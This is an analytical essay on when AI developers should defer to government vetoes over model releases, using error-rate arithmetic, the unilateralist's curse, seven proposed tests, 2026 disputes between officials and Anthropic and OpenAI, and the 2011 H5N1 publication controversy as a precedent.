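AI developers can be in the same position. Suppose five companies each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 41%. If each model must also pass an independent government review with the same error rate, the chance falls to about 5%. If officials review only one of the five companies, it falls only to 35%.

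### What a second judge adds

Adding a second judge also blocks more safe models. Suppose that the company and the government each pass 10% of unsafe models and block 20% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a release, only 1% of unsafe models get through (0.1 × 0.1) instead of 10%. But 36% of safe models are blocked instead of 20%, because only 64% are passed by both (0.8 × 0.8).

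| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 36% |
| Either can insist on release | 19% | 4% |

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how many models are unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. Compared with letting the company decide alone, requiring both to agree prevents 9 unsafe releases and blocks another 144 safe models. So the check is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than 16 times as much harm as blocking a safe model.

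On these invented numbers, when the company passes a model and the government blocks it, the company is right 16 times out of 17. It should still comply if releasing the one unsafe model would do enough harm. This is much easier to accept if complying means a two-week delay than if it means a permanent ban.

In the last row of the table, the company also gives way when officials want less caution. Compared with the company deciding alone, this rule releases 9 more unsafe models and keeps 144 safe ones from being withheld, so the break-even point is again 16. Anyone who thinks an unsafe release is more than 16 times as bad as withholding a safe model should want companies to accept a government's "no" and resist its "yes", and anyone who puts the ratio lower should want the reverse. The reason to lean towards caution is that the harm could be severe and irreversible, not the arithmetic itself.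 A company's "no" is also more believable because it goes against the company's financial interest in selling.

Giving more agencies a veto can keep safe models from being released. Bostrom and colleagues describe this kind of problem as the mirror image of the unilateralist's curse: any one member of a group can block something good, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. In late June, several agencies thought that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. If four agencies must all agree and each independently blocks 20% of safe models, together they block 59%. A company has good reason to respect a single considered decision by the government, but less reason to wait for approval from every office that wants a say.

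These figures hold only if the judges make mistakes independently. If officials mainly read the company's own test results, they will often make the same mistakes as the company. If they copy its verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the double check lets through 5.5% of unsafe models instead of 1%, and blocks 28% of safe ones. If they always copy the company, the second check has no effect.

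Yet sharing evidence also improves each side's judgement, and is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse. The sensible compromise is for the company to share the model and its known weaknesses, and for officials to run their own tests and reach a view before they see the company's conclusion.

A developer that can't find out what others think can still raise its own standard for release. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. In one version of the 2016 model, with two people, each should act only if the action looks better than neutral by about half a standard deviation. With four people, the margin rises to one standard deviation.

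In a 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree on what is true should "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinion but letting a law, a vote or an institution decide what happens. The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote on the leak could have included the public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly. A developer faces a less severe conflict than Ellsberg did, because it can usually publish its objections to a restriction without releasing the model.

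### What a developer can do

The choice is wider than obeying or refusing. These responses run from the most cooperative to the least:

| Response | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree | Anthropic appears to have kept new models from British testers |
| Agree and object publicly | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 and criticised the arrangement the same day |
| Negotiate terms | Anthropic worked with officials for weeks before expanding Project Glasswing |
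| Sue while obeying | Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk |
| Refuse a request | Amodei reportedly resisted calls to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily |
| Decline the business | Anthropic would not sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms |
| Disobey an order | No known case |

A company can combine several of these responses. Between June 12 and June 15, Anthropic resisted a request, obeyed an order, objected in public and sent engineers to negotiate. A company can also negotiate and sue at the same time, and should consider doing both if an order lasts more than a few weeks.

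Disobeying an order to withhold a model would almost never be justified, because the company can ask a court to suspend the order and can release the model later. But refusing an order to supply a model without its safeguards might be right if the company had strong evidence that supplying it would cause grave harm, and no court would act in time. The company should then refuse openly and accept the legal consequences, so that judges and voters can decide whether it was right.

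### Seven tests for cooperation

A developer can use seven questions to choose among these responses:

1. Legal force: is this an order or a request? The company should obey an order unless a court suspends it, apart from the extreme case of forced supply.
2. Direction: do officials want more caution or less?
3. Evidence: have they shown somebody at the company why they are worried?
4. Time limit: is there a date or a condition that ends the restriction?
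5. Equal treatment: do competitors with similar models face the same demand?
6. Appeal: can somebody other than the official who made the decision review it?
7. Reversibility: if the company goes along and officials turn out to be wrong, how much can it undo?

A company should first ask whether officials want more caution or less, and should start by agreeing to requests for more and refusing requests for less. The other questions determine how long it should comply and how strongly it should object. If officials say there is an emergency, the company should delay for a few days even if they offer no evidence and no way to appeal, because they may not have had time to prepare. If they still haven't provided evidence after a few weeks, the company should say publicly when it intends to release the model. Otherwise officials could effectively ban the model by repeatedly asking for two-week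 delays.

Equal treatment of developers matters for safety as well as fairness. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Restricting one developer does little good if a similar model is already on sale. It also gives every developer a reason to resist being the one restricted.

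### How the tests apply to the disputes of 2026

In April, the White House asked for more caution with Mythos Preview, a model that had just taken over a simulated network. But the request had no announced end date, and officials were partly protecting their own supply of computing power. Negotiating was the right response, and Anthropic could reasonably have set a deadline.

OpenAI was right to accept the limited launch of GPT-5.6, because the delay was short and OpenAI could easily undo it. It was also right to object publicly, because officials published no evidence and gave excluded companies no way to appeal.

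The September request about British testers fails the direction test, although it looks like caution. It removed an independent judge by restricting who could check a model rather than who could use it. The companies could have refused, or agreed to wait a few days while US agencies secured their own systems.

Anthropic had to obey the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it was right to object. The order had no end date or special appeal process, and officials had not treated a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. But before the order, when officials were still asking, Anthropic should probably have offered to take Fable 5 down for a few days, because it could have ended the pause once the evidence justified doing so.

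Astra was the easiest case. The government's review was voluntary and fitted within a delay OpenAI had already chosen, so there was little to object to except the secrecy of the rules.

The Pentagon wanted less caution, and no law required Anthropic to sell to it, so the company was entitled to refuse. The tests give more support to its judgement that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons than to its judgement about surveillance law, where it had no special expertise.

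The situation is different for staff at both companies who doubt their strongest internal models, because officials are not reported to have asked for a release. The lack of a request gives management no reason to overrule those staff.

### The bird flu papers

A similar dispute arose in biology in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it didn't pass easily between humans. *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers explaining the teams' methods.

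After White House security staff raised concerns about the manuscripts, the health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. It voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

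On December 20, the government asked the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations non-binding and said that officials were working on a secure system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) described the request as unprecedented. The journals agreed in principle, provided the government set up that system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

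In February 2012, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

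The majority no longer thought that the papers would help anyone misuse the research in the near term. The mutations described in the revised versions did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought that the details might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that the altered virus in Fouchier's revised paper did seem to have both properties, and that health agencies weren't equipped to make much use of the details soon.

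The 2011 request does well on most of the seven tests. It had no legal force, but it called for more caution and applied equally to both papers, and outside experts gave public reasons for it. Withholding the details left the journals free to publish them later, while publishing them would have been irreversible. There was no deadline and no formal appeal, though the second review worked much like one. The journals were right to agree and to attach a condition.

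The reversal shows why a company should be able to ask officials to reconsider. It doesn't prove that the first request was a mistake, because the board had better evidence the second time. The journals' condition also mattered, because in March the board was still calling for a workable system of controlled access. Without one, a redacted paper might have kept the details from the health researchers who needed them. A developer can control access more easily, because it can give trusted partners a hosted model and later cut them off.

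The process also had serious faults. Ehrlich (2014) writes in *H5N1* that officials should have spotted the danger long before the scientists had papers ready to publish. Secrecy led to leaks and misunderstandings that the board's members couldn't correct without breaking confidentiality. The Dutch government also invoked European export law over the research, 14 years before the US government used American export law against Anthropic.

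Ehrlich, a retired judge, proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget. Any agency that had funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it, because of its conflict of interest. By the same principle, an agency that wants early use of a model would have only a limited role in deciding who else may have it.

### What the companies and their critics want

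Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced a detailed proposal for a law that would give officials the blocking power Amodei called for in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would require independent tests of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's full framework (2026) adds that following the federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. This is valuable because a company that could blame the government for approving a model would have less reason to use its own judgement.

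OpenAI has been less specific about a veto. When it limited GPT-5.6, it said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", but it didn't say whether officials should be able to block a release. It clearly didn't want them to keep approving customers. Its position would satisfy the tests for time limits and perhaps equal treatment, but it leaves open what happens if OpenAI and officials still disagree when a review ends.

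Critics of the government mostly object to how it acted. Gleave told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called government access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". They also accept that voluntary review puts developers that take part at a disadvantage, because they will launch later than those that don't.

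Others distrust Anthropic's motives. Axios expected critics to say that it was proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the June order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" but points out that Anthropic had urged governments to take this kind of power and might gain from the industry's wish for a more predictable process. A large company can afford tests that a start-up can't. That is a reason to exempt smaller models and to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but not a reason to prefer a phone call to a legal process.

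### Can a company apply these tests fairly?

The most serious problem with the seven tests is that the company applies them to its own case. The argument for deferring to officials began with the company's financial interest in release, and the tests let that interest influence the decision again. A good legal team could always argue that an inconvenient request lacked evidence or treated a competitor better. Raz's theory strengthens the objection, because a company that re-examines every instruction isn't treating officials as an authority.

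The tests limit this problem in two ways. First, a developer can't use them to escape a short delay, because it should accept one even if officials have shown it no evidence. Second, most of the seven questions are about facts that outsiders could check, such as whether a restriction has an end date or whether a rival faces the same restriction, and none is about whether the developer thinks its model is safe. A developer could publish its answers each time and let an outside evaluator dispute them.

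This reply is incomplete because outsiders can't check what officials said in a classified briefing, and a company may honestly underrate evidence that would cost it a billion dollars. A law with published criteria, deadlines and an appeal to a court would be better, because the company could follow the process without first deciding whether the process deserved to be followed. Until such a law exists, a company could avoid judging its own case by promising to do whatever officials asked, but in February that promise would have required Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons because the Pentagon told it to.
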